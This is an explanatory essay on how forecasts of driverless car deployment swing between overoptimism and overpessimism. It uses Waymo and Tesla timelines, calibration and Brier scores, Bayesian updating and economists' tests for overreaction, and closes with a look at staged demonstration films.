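# Overoptimism and overpessimism in forecasts of technology deployment

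## Driverless cars as a test of forecasting

A deployment forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about when, or how widely, people will use a technology in everyday life. Forecasters often bring such dates too far forward after an impressive demonstration, then push them too far back after a missed deadline or an accident. Driverless cars are a good way to study this habit because engineers, executives and journalists have publicly predicted dates for them for more than a decade, and many of those dates have now passed. They are also a narrow test, since they are a single technology developed by a few firms.

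*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects forecasts about self-driving cars for 2020. *The Guardian* predicted in 2015 that from 2020 its readers would be permanent backseat drivers, and *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by then. Mitchell concluded that none of these predictions had come true, and as worded, they had not. But in October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. A 2015 forecast only that the public would be riding in driverless taxis somewhere by the end of 2020 would have been correct, with less than three months to spare.

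### Demonstration, first service, wide use

A demonstration shows that a machine can do something at least once, under conditions its makers choose. In 2008 a converted Toyota Prius delivered a pizza across the San Francisco Bay Bridge, with a police escort, for a television program. A first public service begins when ordinary people can order a ride on an ordinary day. Driverless cars reached that point in Phoenix about twelve years after the pizza delivery. Wide use has no agreed threshold, so a forecaster has to pick one, such as a share of all car trips or the share of the population that can hail a ride. In October 2026 about 11.3 million people, roughly one American in thirty, lived inside Waymo's service areas. That is large for a first service but far short of replacing the private car.

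Demonstrating a driverless car, running a service and reaching wide use have different requirements, so a date for one is little help in predicting the others. A demonstration needs one good run. A service needs serious failures to be rare over millions of miles, along with permits, depots and staff. Wide use also needs a price that people will pay and enough cars to meet the demand.

Driverless car services go through several stages between launch and wide use, and loose forecasts don't distinguish them. A company may carry its own employees first, then invited riders, then everyone, usually in only part of a city. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (September 1, 2026) reported that Waymo had begun taking public riders in certain areas of Tampa, San Diego and Denver. Six weeks later, Waymo let anyone hail a car in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio, but in Las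 Vegas it was still admitting riders gradually to a service area of 24 square miles.

Even the number of cities served depends on the definition used. In November 2026 Waymo had paid driverless service in 15 US metropolitan areas, counting Denver and Las Vegas, where new riders still joined a waitlist. Without those two the number is 13, the number of operating areas given in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A forecast of "14 cities by the end of November" would have been right if Denver and Las Vegas were counted and wrong if they were not.

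### What "driverless" means

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. Forecasts of driverless cars mostly concern three of them:

- At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment.
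- At Level 4, high driving automation, the system does all the driving inside a defined area and set of conditions, and if something fails it brings the car to a safe state without human help.
- At Level 5, full driving automation, the system does the same wherever and whenever a human driver could reasonably drive.

A level describes the feature in use and the role its designers gave the human. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as an example of Level 2. The car follows its lane and the vehicle ahead, and the driver must keep monitoring. A video of a Level 2 car finishing a trip with nobody touching the wheel can look just like a video of a Level 4 car to a viewer who does not know the level, although only the Level 4 car could have made the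 trip with an empty driver's seat.

Engineers call the area and conditions in which a feature works its operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples: a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a single neighborhood in good weather. The domain can shrink as well as grow. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country too. The cars were still Level 4 but could no longer make freeway trips, a change that a forecast of automation level alone would not capture.

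The level numbers don't indicate the order in which the levels will reach the market, according to SAE's summary sheet, *Automated driving*, though people also tend to read them as a sequence in which Level 5 follows Level 4. Level 4 taxis arrived while most private buyers could get nothing beyond Level 2, and no company sells a Level 5 car today. The words in common use are even vaguer. SAE International lists both "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms, and many of the public forecasts rely on one or the other.

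Robotaxi here means a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. Tesla's Robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025. By November 2026 it ran without a supervisor in several cities in Texas and Florida, but a safety supervisor still rode along in the San Francisco Bay Area, so only the Texas and Florida cars count.

Robotaxis have remote assistance staff, who answer questions or give instructions when the driving software is unsure. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that keeps driving on its own information while it waits for an answer, and most such situations resolve before anyone replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the staff do not watch cars continuously and that the software may reject their suggestions. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

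Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, disputes the conclusion that Waymo draws from this. In his view, a remote worker who tells the car the color of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and a reported Waymo mishap involved exactly that. Waymo calls the worker's answer one input among several. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a computer for decades. With one remote worker for every 43 cars, Waymo cannot be driving its whole fleet by remote control. But Koopman's narrower point still holds, because a few seconds of human perception at a hard intersection may matter more than hours of uneventful driving. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to seven companies, among them Tesla, Zoox and Aurora, and concluded that the industry still relies on remote workers to get cars through difficult situations.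 A forecaster who means "no human involved at all" should therefore make clear that this had not happened by 2026.

### Four kinds of prediction

A company target is a date that a firm announces as its goal, usually without a probability. Several carmakers chose 2020 for driverless cars. An early date helps a firm attract investors and engineers and gives its staff a deadline, so the target reflects what the firm wants as well as what it expects. Readers who treat the target as the firm's best guess will usually expect the technology too early.

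An expert opinion is the forecast of one informed person, and some are much more precise than others. Mitchell quotes two about artificial intelligence in general. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a widely used textbook, expects superintelligent AI "probably" within the lifetime of his children. Legg's forecast is easier to check because it gives an approximate date. Both are capability forecasts, which concern when a system will be able to do a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that. An expert who judges capability well may still know little about permits, insurance or the cost of a fleet.

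In the 2016 and 2018 surveys of AI researchers that Mitchell cites, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2060. The median, or middle answer, limits the influence of a few extreme answers, but it also hides the wide disagreement in both directions that Mitchell notes. It can also stay the same when half the respondents move their dates earlier and the other half move theirs later. And readers can easily mistake a 50 percent date for a prediction that human-level AI will arrive that year, when the respondent thinks it is equally likely to arrive later.

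A crowd or market probability combines many people's guesses into one number that changes as news arrives. On a forecasting website such as Metaculus, participants enter probabilities and the site aggregates them. On a prediction market, they trade a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30 percent. These probabilities are best suited to studying overreaction because they form a dated series that anyone can compare with the news. However, prices on distant events are less reliable because few traders want to tie up money for ten years, and the outcome of a question can depend on its exact wording, such as "open to the public" or "without a safety driver".

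### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 30 percent chance, about thirty of them should occur. A single event can show that a forecaster is badly calibrated only if the forecaster called it certain or impossible.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts a number on accuracy. For each forecast one takes the difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares over all N forecasts:

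Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If a company promises to open in ten new cities next year and opens in only three, an optimist who gave each city a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 on each of the three and 0.81 on each of the other seven, an average of 0.57. The table compares this with other forecasts for the same ten cities.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score |
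|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% for every city | 0.57 |
| Pessimist | 5% for every city | 0.27 |
| Forecaster who knows the usual success rate | 30% for every city | 0.21 |
| Forecaster who can also tell cities apart | 60% for five cities, three of which open; 0% for the other five | 0.12 |

The pessimist scores better than the optimist but slightly worse than someone who says 50 percent every time, who would score 0.25. The last two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but the second of them scores better because they can tell likely cities from unlikely ones, which calibration alone does not measure.

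A company's target for driverless cars carries no probability, so nobody can score it without first guessing how confident the firm was. Forecasts for different cities are also correlated. An order from a California regulator led Waymo to suspend freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Ten forecasts about ten cities may therefore amount to only two or three independent tests, which makes their combined score weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

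### From the desert races to fifteen cities

The modern history of driverless cars starts with three races organized by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. No entrant finished the first, across the Mojave Desert in 2004. Five finished a desert course in 2005, when a Stanford University team won, and several completed a course with traffic on the streets of a closed air base in 2007. Google hired some of the Stanford engineers and started its own project in January 2009, which it made public in October 2010 and named Waymo in 2016. Waymo began testing on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017. It launched a ride service in Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers still on some trips, and opened the service to the public without them in October 2020. Expansion was slow at first, and in 2023 an accident led Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi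 company, to suspend its operations. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to all riders in June 2024 and its Los Angeles service in November, fifteen years after the secret project began (Liedtke, 2024, *Waymo's robotaxis now open to anyone who wants a driverless ride*). It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and ten more metropolitan areas in 2026, for a total of 15 by November.

Public expectations took a different course over the same years. Confident forecasts mostly put the arrival of driverless cars around 2020. When those dates passed, and more so after 2023, many observers concluded that driverless cars were decades away or would never come. The service then tripled its number of cities within a year. Mitchell places the confident forecasts and their failure in an older cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment about AI. She quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1984 warning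 about what would happen to research funding if "autonomous vehicles fail to roll."

Early optimism about driverless cars gave way to deep pessimism, and deployment then grew rapidly. This sequence alone does not prove that forecasters overreacted to news. The swing was an overreaction only if forecasts changed by more than the evidence available at the time justified. People who became more doubtful in 2021 had seen deadlines pass with almost nothing to show for them, and later growth does not mean their doubt was unreasonable.

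## How to tell overreaction from a justified change of mind

To show that a forecaster overreacted, one has to know how large a change the news justified. Bayes' rule can determine this for a single item of news if the forecaster can estimate how likely that news was. When nobody can estimate that likelihood, economists test statistically for overreaction across a long record of forecasts, without judging any single item.

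### One missed deadline

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 60 percent is odds of 1.5. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. News that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast, however dramatic it is.

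Suppose an analyst gives a 60 percent chance that a company will open a robotaxi service to the public within three years. The company has promised to begin testing without safety drivers by June, but it misses that date. The analyst thinks a company on course to open in time would miss such a date 60 percent of the time, because test schedules slip for many reasons, and a company not on course would miss it 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Multiplying the original odds of 1.5 by this ratio gives odds of 1, so the forecast falls from 60 percent to 50.

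A second analyst also starts at 60 percent but drops to 20 after the same news. The odds fall from 1.5 to 0.25, which implies a likelihood ratio of one sixth. Even if a company that is off course always misses such deadlines, that ratio requires that a company on course miss at most one in six. Unless the company has been that punctual, the second analyst has overreacted. The two analysts disagree about how reliable the company's interim deadlines are, and its past record can help settle that.

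The first analyst's numbers also determine how far the forecast should have risen if the company had met the date. That news would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4, raising the odds to 6 and the forecast to 86 percent. Before June, the analyst put the probability of a miss at 72 percent. The probability-weighted average of the two possible later forecasts was therefore 0.72 × 50 + 0.28 × 86, or 60 percent, the same as the original forecast. For every consistent forecaster, this average equals the current forecast, so anyone who expects to be more pessimistic next year, on average, should lower the forecast today. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

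### Dates that slip when nothing happens

A year in which a technology fails to arrive can also justify a lower forecast for a fixed date, even if no company has missed a deadline and no car has crashed. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant 10 percent a year, applied continuously, the chance of arrival within t years is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which is 50 percent for seven years. (Counting in whole years, with exactly 10 percent in each, gives 52.) After five years without arrival, the chance of arrival in the remaining two is 18 percent.

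| Years passed without arrival | Chance of arrival within the original seven years | Year by which arrival is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7 |
| 1 | 45% | 8 |
| 3 | 33% | 10 |
| 5 | 18% | 12 |
| 6 | 10% | 13 |

This forecaster has not changed any opinion about the technology. The chance of arrival in the coming year is the same at the bottom of the table as at the top. Yet after five years, the forecast for the original date has fallen by almost two thirds, and the expected date has moved back five years. A reader who saw only the two forecasts might easily mistake the change for a loss of confidence in the technology.

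A forecast arrival date can reasonably slip by more than a year per year if the forecaster was unsure of the hazard rate. If a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 20 percent or 5 percent a year, the median arrival date is about six and a half years away. Five years without arrival are about half as probable under the fast rate as under the slow one, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the fast rate falls from 50 percent to 32. The median date is then about eight and a half years away, seven years later than first forecast.

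A forecaster who never expected an early arrival should push the date back less, or not at all. Such a forecaster might give driverless taxis no chance for five years, while engineers collected driving data, and a hazard rate of 35 percent in each of the two years after that. This forecaster also starts with a 50 percent chance of arrival within seven years, and after five years without driverless taxis still gives 50 percent for the same deadline. So the passing of time can justify a large fall in probability or none, and a forecast that gives only one date does not show which. Those who grew doubtful about driverless cars around 2021 may have been following either of the first two patterns. To show that they overreacted, one would need to know how, before the deadlines passed, they had spread their probabilities over the years.

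### Adding up the changes

Outsiders rarely know a forecaster's likelihood ratios or hazard rates. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs neither. The test is based on the idea that a rational person who keeps changing a forecast must be learning something, and so should on average become more certain.

The test compares movement with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half and is zero when the forecaster is sure. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is zero once a question resolves, so the expected movement over the whole life of the question is p(1 − p) at the starting forecast.

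The proof starts with a single step from p to q, for which movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's next forecast equals the present one on average, so p − q averages zero whatever p is, and so does the whole expression. The result holds for any kind of news arriving on any schedule. The formula also indicates that the test detects a tendency for forecasts to drift back toward one half after moving away from it.

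For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0, and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, and the movement is 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a city will have robotaxis by a certain date. The forecast starts at 0.6, falls to 0.3 after a crash, climbs to 0.7 after an impressive demonstration, drops to 0.2 after a missed deadline, and ends at 0 when the date passes. The changes are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.54. The expected movement is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so this forecast moved more than twice as much as expected.

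That is suspicious but doesn't prove overreaction, because 0.24 is only the average for a rational forecaster. One who meets a run of strong but conflicting news will sometimes move by 0.54 or more, though Markov's inequality implies that this happens at most 44 percent of the time (0.24/0.54). For a forecast starting at one half, Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement above about 2.07 would occur less than 5 percent of the time, and they suspect that the true limit is closer to 1.31. Movement on a single question would therefore have to be much larger than in the example to be evidence of overreaction by itself.

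Too little movement on one question is even harder to interpret. The forecaster in the table above, who slides from 50 percent to 0 in seven yearly steps, has a total movement of only about 0.04 against an expected 0.25. This is not an error, because in the other half of cases the technology arrives and the forecast jumps to 100 percent, which adds much more movement. Checking whether average movement matches the expected amount requires a set of questions that includes some technologies that arrived and some that did not.

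The collection of questions has to be large. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use the standard version of the test only when total movement across the questions is at least 3, which would take about a dozen questions like this one with ordinary movement. Even then the test would miss most moderate errors. In their simulations, where forecasters overweighted each item of news by raising its likelihood ratio to the power 1.2, the test detected this overreaction 10 percent of the time with 10 questions, 23 percent with 30 and 62 percent with 100.

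Their largest set of human forecasts did pass these thresholds. It contained 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Forecasts moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and 64 percent of the volunteers moved too much. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to produce this. Moving too much also looks like a personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

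Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came much closer to the rational benchmark. Across about 286,000 sporting events they moved 4.6 percent too much, and only 1.2 percent too much once Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades. Markets may therefore cancel some of the excess movement in individuals' beliefs, though pricing a football match with thousands of bettors is much easier than pricing a thinly traded question about a technology ten years away.

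One likely source of excess movement is base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to one's earlier beliefs when news arrives. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that this habit can keep a person's beliefs following the latest signals without ever settling. This may explain why some forecasters swing between extremes. Someone who gives too little weight to years of slow progress will decide after a crash that the technology will never arrive, then swing back after a good demonstration because they now give too little weight to the crash. Even mild neglect can cause large excess movement. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster who shrank earlier evidence by 15 percent at each step, measured in log-odds, moved 66 percent too much.

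Calibration does not reveal this fault. A forecaster who uses only the latest signal, and reads it correctly, is perfectly calibrated but fails the movement test badly, because the forecasts keep jumping without becoming more certain.

### Comparing revisions with later errors

Many forecasts are numbers, such as next year's inflation or the number of cities with robotaxis, and for these there is a different test. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced it in 2015, and Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied it widely. The test relates each forecast's eventual error to the last revision of that forecast:

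outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise

If forecasters use their information well, nobody can predict their errors from their revisions, and b is zero. A negative b means that upward revisions tend to go too high and downward revisions too low, which is overreaction. A positive b means that forecasters tend to revise in the right direction but not far enough, which is underreaction. For example, if an analyst moves the expected launch of a service from 2025 to 2030 and it launches in 2028, the revision is +5 years and the error is −2 years, which corresponds to a b of −0.4. If b were −0.4 over many such cases, forecasters would have overshot by an average of 0.4 years for every year they moved a date.

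Bordalo and colleagues used two American surveys, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip survey, each with about 40 forecasters at a time. The data ran to 2016, in some cases from 1968, and included 22 series of forecasts, mostly about a year ahead, for quantities such as growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. For individual forecasters, b was negative in 14 of the 22 series, and 12 of those results were statistically significant at the 10 percent level or better. For the consensus, meaning the average of all the forecasters, b was positive in 17 series, and 12 of those results were significant. Nominal GDP is typical, with a b of −0.22 for individuals and +0.56 for the consensus.

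These results can both be true. Suppose that ten analysts each learn a different fact, and that each fact should move the expected date of a technology by one year. If each analyst overreacts and moves the date by a year and a half, the average forecast also moves by a year and a half, although the ten facts together justify ten years. The average underreacts because no analyst can react to facts that only the others know. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that individuals' response to news is about 50 percent stronger than it should be.

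A survey median and a prominent commentator may therefore err in opposite directions about the same technology. A whole field probably overreacts mainly when its members all see the same news, such as a widely shared video or a fatal accident. In a review of the evidence in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that individuals' beliefs, and sometimes the consensus, are too optimistic in good times and too pessimistic in bad times.

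Carelessness alone can produce a negative b in this regression, which matters for informal forecasts. If someone writes 2032 instead of 2030 by mistake, the revision becomes larger and the error moves in the opposite direction. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing the revision of a forecast for one quarter with the error of a forecast for another, and individuals still appeared to overreact. However, they underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates.

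### Weak news and strong news

Whether people overreact depends partly on how strong the evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports three experiments with 500 participants each. In the first, a computer picked one of two decks of cards at random and showed one card from it. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held and had to give the probability that the card came from each deck. The card was very weak evidence when the decks had nearly the same mix of suits, and strong evidence when the mixes were very different.

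Almost everyone revised their estimate in the right direction, but the size of the revision varied too little with the strength of the evidence. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. They overreacted to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to evidence above it. On the curve that the economists fitted to the answers, news that should multiply the odds by 1.05 multiplies them by about 1.09, and news that should multiply them by 20 multiplies them by less than 8. Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people know a signal's direction but are unsure of its strength, so they shift their estimate of its strength toward a moderate value.

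The second experiment gave the same result with decks that were not equally likely at the start. In the third, basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when one basket matters little, and underreacted in the fourth, when it can decide the game.

Markets showed the same pattern over time. Augenblick and colleagues applied the movement test to bets on about 260,000 sporting events and to roughly twenty years of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices moved too much when the end of a game or the expiry of an option was far off and a day's news contained little information. Within two weeks of expiry, option prices moved as much as they should or too little. Averaging over an option's whole life would have hidden this change. An earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler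 (2021), also describes a task in which participants could buy signals, in the form of cards, before guessing. They bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

If this carries over to technology, forecasters should overreact to each small piece of evidence, such as one demonstration or one delayed test, when the outcome is years away. They should underreact to decisive evidence, such as a driverless service that the public can use every day. Participants in the experiments also reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength. Months of uneventful driving may therefore influence people less than one vivid event that deserves no more weight.

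The extension has limits, because the theory assumes that people know whether news should raise or lower their forecast. A robotaxi accident should fairly clearly lower it, but a new safety rule might delay a service or make it easier to approve. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to underreact when they are unsure of the direction. In the model in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people neglect several features of a problem at once, and the simple pattern for weak and strong signals can fail.

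### What the tests would need from technology forecasts

Most public forecasts about driverless cars cannot be used in these tests. The movement test needs a series of probabilities that one person, market or website updates until the answer is known, for a question with fixed wording and a fixed deadline. The series has to include the final outcome. The researcher also has to include questions that resolved without a dramatic reversal, since a sample of famous reversals would show excess movement because of how it was chosen.

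A series of predicted dates is not enough to show whether a forecaster overreacted. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be likely for some rational forecaster if there is no limit on that forecaster's initial uncertainty. Suppose someone expects a technology in 2030, changes this to 2036 and then to 2029, and sees it arrive in 2032. The squared changes add up to 36 + 49 + 9 = 94. If the forecaster's initial standard deviation was five years, the expected total for a rational forecaster is 25, and the changes look excessive. If it was ten years, the expected total is 100, and the changes are ordinary. To let others judge this, forecasters would need to publish a range with at least their first predicted date.

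Independent questions are also scarce. Forecasts for different cities are correlated, so a hundred independent questions would have to come from many technologies and countries. In thin markets, a few small trades can push a price up and down without any news, and the test would count that as overreaction.

The error-on-revision regression works better with yearly quantities than with arrival dates. The number of metropolitan areas with a paid driverless service can be counted at the end of every year, but a technology that never arrives has no arrival date to compare with the forecast. Dropping these technologies would bias the result, because it would remove cases in which forecasters postponed the date but not by enough. Each forecaster would have to predict the same quantity at least twice before the outcome is known. Bordalo and colleagues kept only forecasters with at least ten observations.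 Robotaxis opened to the public in 2020, so by the end of 2025 there were only six year-end counts to forecast.

To find out whether demonstrations and accidents caused excess movement, a researcher would need a dated list of news items, with an estimate of each item's likelihood ratio made before the outcome was known. People who already know that Waymo went on to expand will find it hard to judge how discouraging the news looked in 2021.

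## How demonstrations and company targets made forecasts too early

Tests for overreaction need a series of probabilities, but before 2020 people forecasting driverless cars almost always published dates instead. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) collected 31 of these forecasts, the oldest from 1940, as part of their argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that AI will take longer than many people expect. They graded 27 as overoptimistic and four as unknown. In their view, forecasters repeatedly saw unreliable early demonstrations and wrongly concluded that a reliable system was only years away.

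### What the archived dates promised

Eight companies made fourteen of the predictions between 2012 and 2019. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders graded all fourteen as overoptimistic. The table gives the dates they recorded.

| Who | Said in | Date named | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder | 2012 | 2017 | Waymo's first public driverless service, in Phoenix, October 2020 |
| Two Nissan executives | 2013 | 2020 | No driverless Nissan on sale |
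| Audi | 2014 and 2017 | 2017, then 2020 | No driverless Audi on sale |
| A director of Google's car project | 2014 | 2017–2020 | Waymo's Phoenix service, October 2020 |
| Mark Fields, Ford chief executive | 2015 | 2020 | Waymo's Phoenix service, October 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla chief executive | 2015 | 2017 | Invitation-only Tesla taxis in Austin, June 2025 |
| Baidu's chief scientist | 2016 | 2019 | Trial taxi service with the carmaker FAW, 2019 |
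| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | 2021 | Ford moved the date to 2022, then left its driverless venture |
| BMW's chief executive | 2016 | 2021 | No driverless BMW fleet |
| Lyft | 2016 | 2021 | Lyft closed its self-driving project in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2017, 2018 and 2019 | 2019, 2019 and 2020 | Invitation-only Tesla taxis in Austin, June 2025 |

Some of these grades depend on what counts as the arrival of self-driving cars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that they took some predictions to mean "widespread" or "available for sale", and that pilot taxi programs might otherwise make a few of them true. Waymo's Phoenix service, for example, opened within the period that the director of Google's project had named. It also met the 2020 date by which Google hoped to commercialize its cars, as reported by Korosec (2015) in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*.

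Brin's forecast was less specific than the date listed beside his name. According to the Mountain View Voice (2012), he said that one could count on one hand the years before people could experience the self-driving cars. He expected Google employees to test them within a year and the general public to get them "several years after that." He also said that the cars had driven only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by a human, which he called not good enough.

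Fields said at a dinner in January 2015 that some company would probably introduce an autonomous vehicle within five years, but that it would not be Ford, according to Transport Topics' *Ford CEO Predicts Driverless Cars on Roads in Five Years*. His prediction was therefore not a target for Ford. Waymo missed the deadline by nine months if it fell in January 2020, but met it if Fields meant the end of that year.

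In 2016, Ford set a target of having a fully autonomous car by 2021. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals, and would work for ride-hailing services before going on sale to consumers (Durbin 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a survey of the technology, gives a later date of 2022 for Ford, and 2021 for the fleet that BMW planned with Intel and the vision-chip maker Mobileye. Rinehart (2024), in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, reports that Ford pulled out of its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022. He also quotes Lyft's president, John Zimmer, who expected most Lyft rides to be in fully autonomous cars within five years.

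On the looser readings, two or three of the fourteen predictions are about right. The others are still too early, several by more than five years. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not record what each forecaster had seen, so their list cannot show that demonstrations caused the errors. The reason to think they did is that a demonstration proves little and viewers tend to conclude too much from it.

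### How one good run becomes a date

A company demonstrating a driverless car chooses the route, the weather and the time of day. Its engineers can map the route in advance and adjust the software until the car handles it. They drive the route several times and publish the best run. Viewers who watch the car handle junctions, traffic and parking conclude that it can drive in general, although they have seen only one successful run on a prepared route. They then assume that only refinement remains and that it will take a few years.

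The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. Mitchell repeats his brother's comparison of it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The comparison goes too far for driverless cars, because Google's early test cars did lead to a public taxi service about ten years after the company revealed them. People who saw those cars in 2010 and expected driverless taxis were right that they would come but underestimated how long they would take.

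A film of a car driving itself is weak evidence of how close the technology is to deployment, because the company can repeat the drive until it succeeds. Suppose a car finishes a chosen route without help half the time. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand, so ten tries give the company a 99.9 percent chance of at least one clean film.

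| Chance of finishing the route on one try | At least one clean run in ten | All ten runs clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 65% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 90% |
| 99.99% | practically 100% | 99.9% |

A viewer might think there is a 20 percent chance that the car is nearly ready and finishes 99.99 percent of its trips, and an 80 percent chance that it finishes only half of them. A film of one clean run chosen from ten is almost equally probable in both cases. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.001, so the viewer's estimate that the car is nearly ready should stay at about 20 percent. If the company had instead committed to publishing all ten runs and all ten were clean, the likelihood ratio would be about 1,000, and the estimate should rise to more than 99 percent.

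Ten successful runs in a row would do little to show whether a car finishes 99 percent of its trips or 99.99 percent. In a service with a thousand trips a day, the less reliable car would fail about ten times a day and the more reliable one about once every ten days.

A film is stronger evidence when the task had seemed out of reach. A car with a 1 percent chance of finishing the route would produce a clean film in ten tries only about one time in ten, so a capable car is about ten times as likely to produce one. The first films of cars driving in city traffic therefore deserved some weight, but later ones deserved much less.

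Musk drew the same distinction himself in 2015. The programmer George Hotz had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month, and he and Musk discussed a bet on whether his system could keep a car in its lane on Interstate 405 from Los Angeles to San Diego. Musk declined because he suspected that Hotz could make it work on one stretch of road but not everywhere. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he told Korosec. In the same interview he said that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. Musk knew the gap between a demonstration and a product was large, but he still badly underestimated how long it would take to close.

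### Tesla's 2016 film

In October 2016 Tesla released a film in which one of its cars drove through side streets, along a highway and into a parking space while the man in the driver's seat never touched the wheel. According to the opening text, he was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself. Musk wrote on Twitter that the car had driven with "no human input at all."

Korosec (2016) noted at the time, in *Watch What Tesla's Fully Autonomous Future Looks Like*, that the drive took place on a sunny day and did not prove that the car could handle the millions of odd situations in a city. She also found it very hard to tell from the film how Tesla compared with Google.

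More than six years later, in 2023, the insurance trade publication Claims Journal reported testimony that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, had given in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said the team had used a three-dimensional map of a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers had taken control during test runs, and a car that was supposed to park itself with no driver had hit a fence in the company's parking lot. Elluswamy said that the film was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system," and that customers could not buy such a system in 2016.

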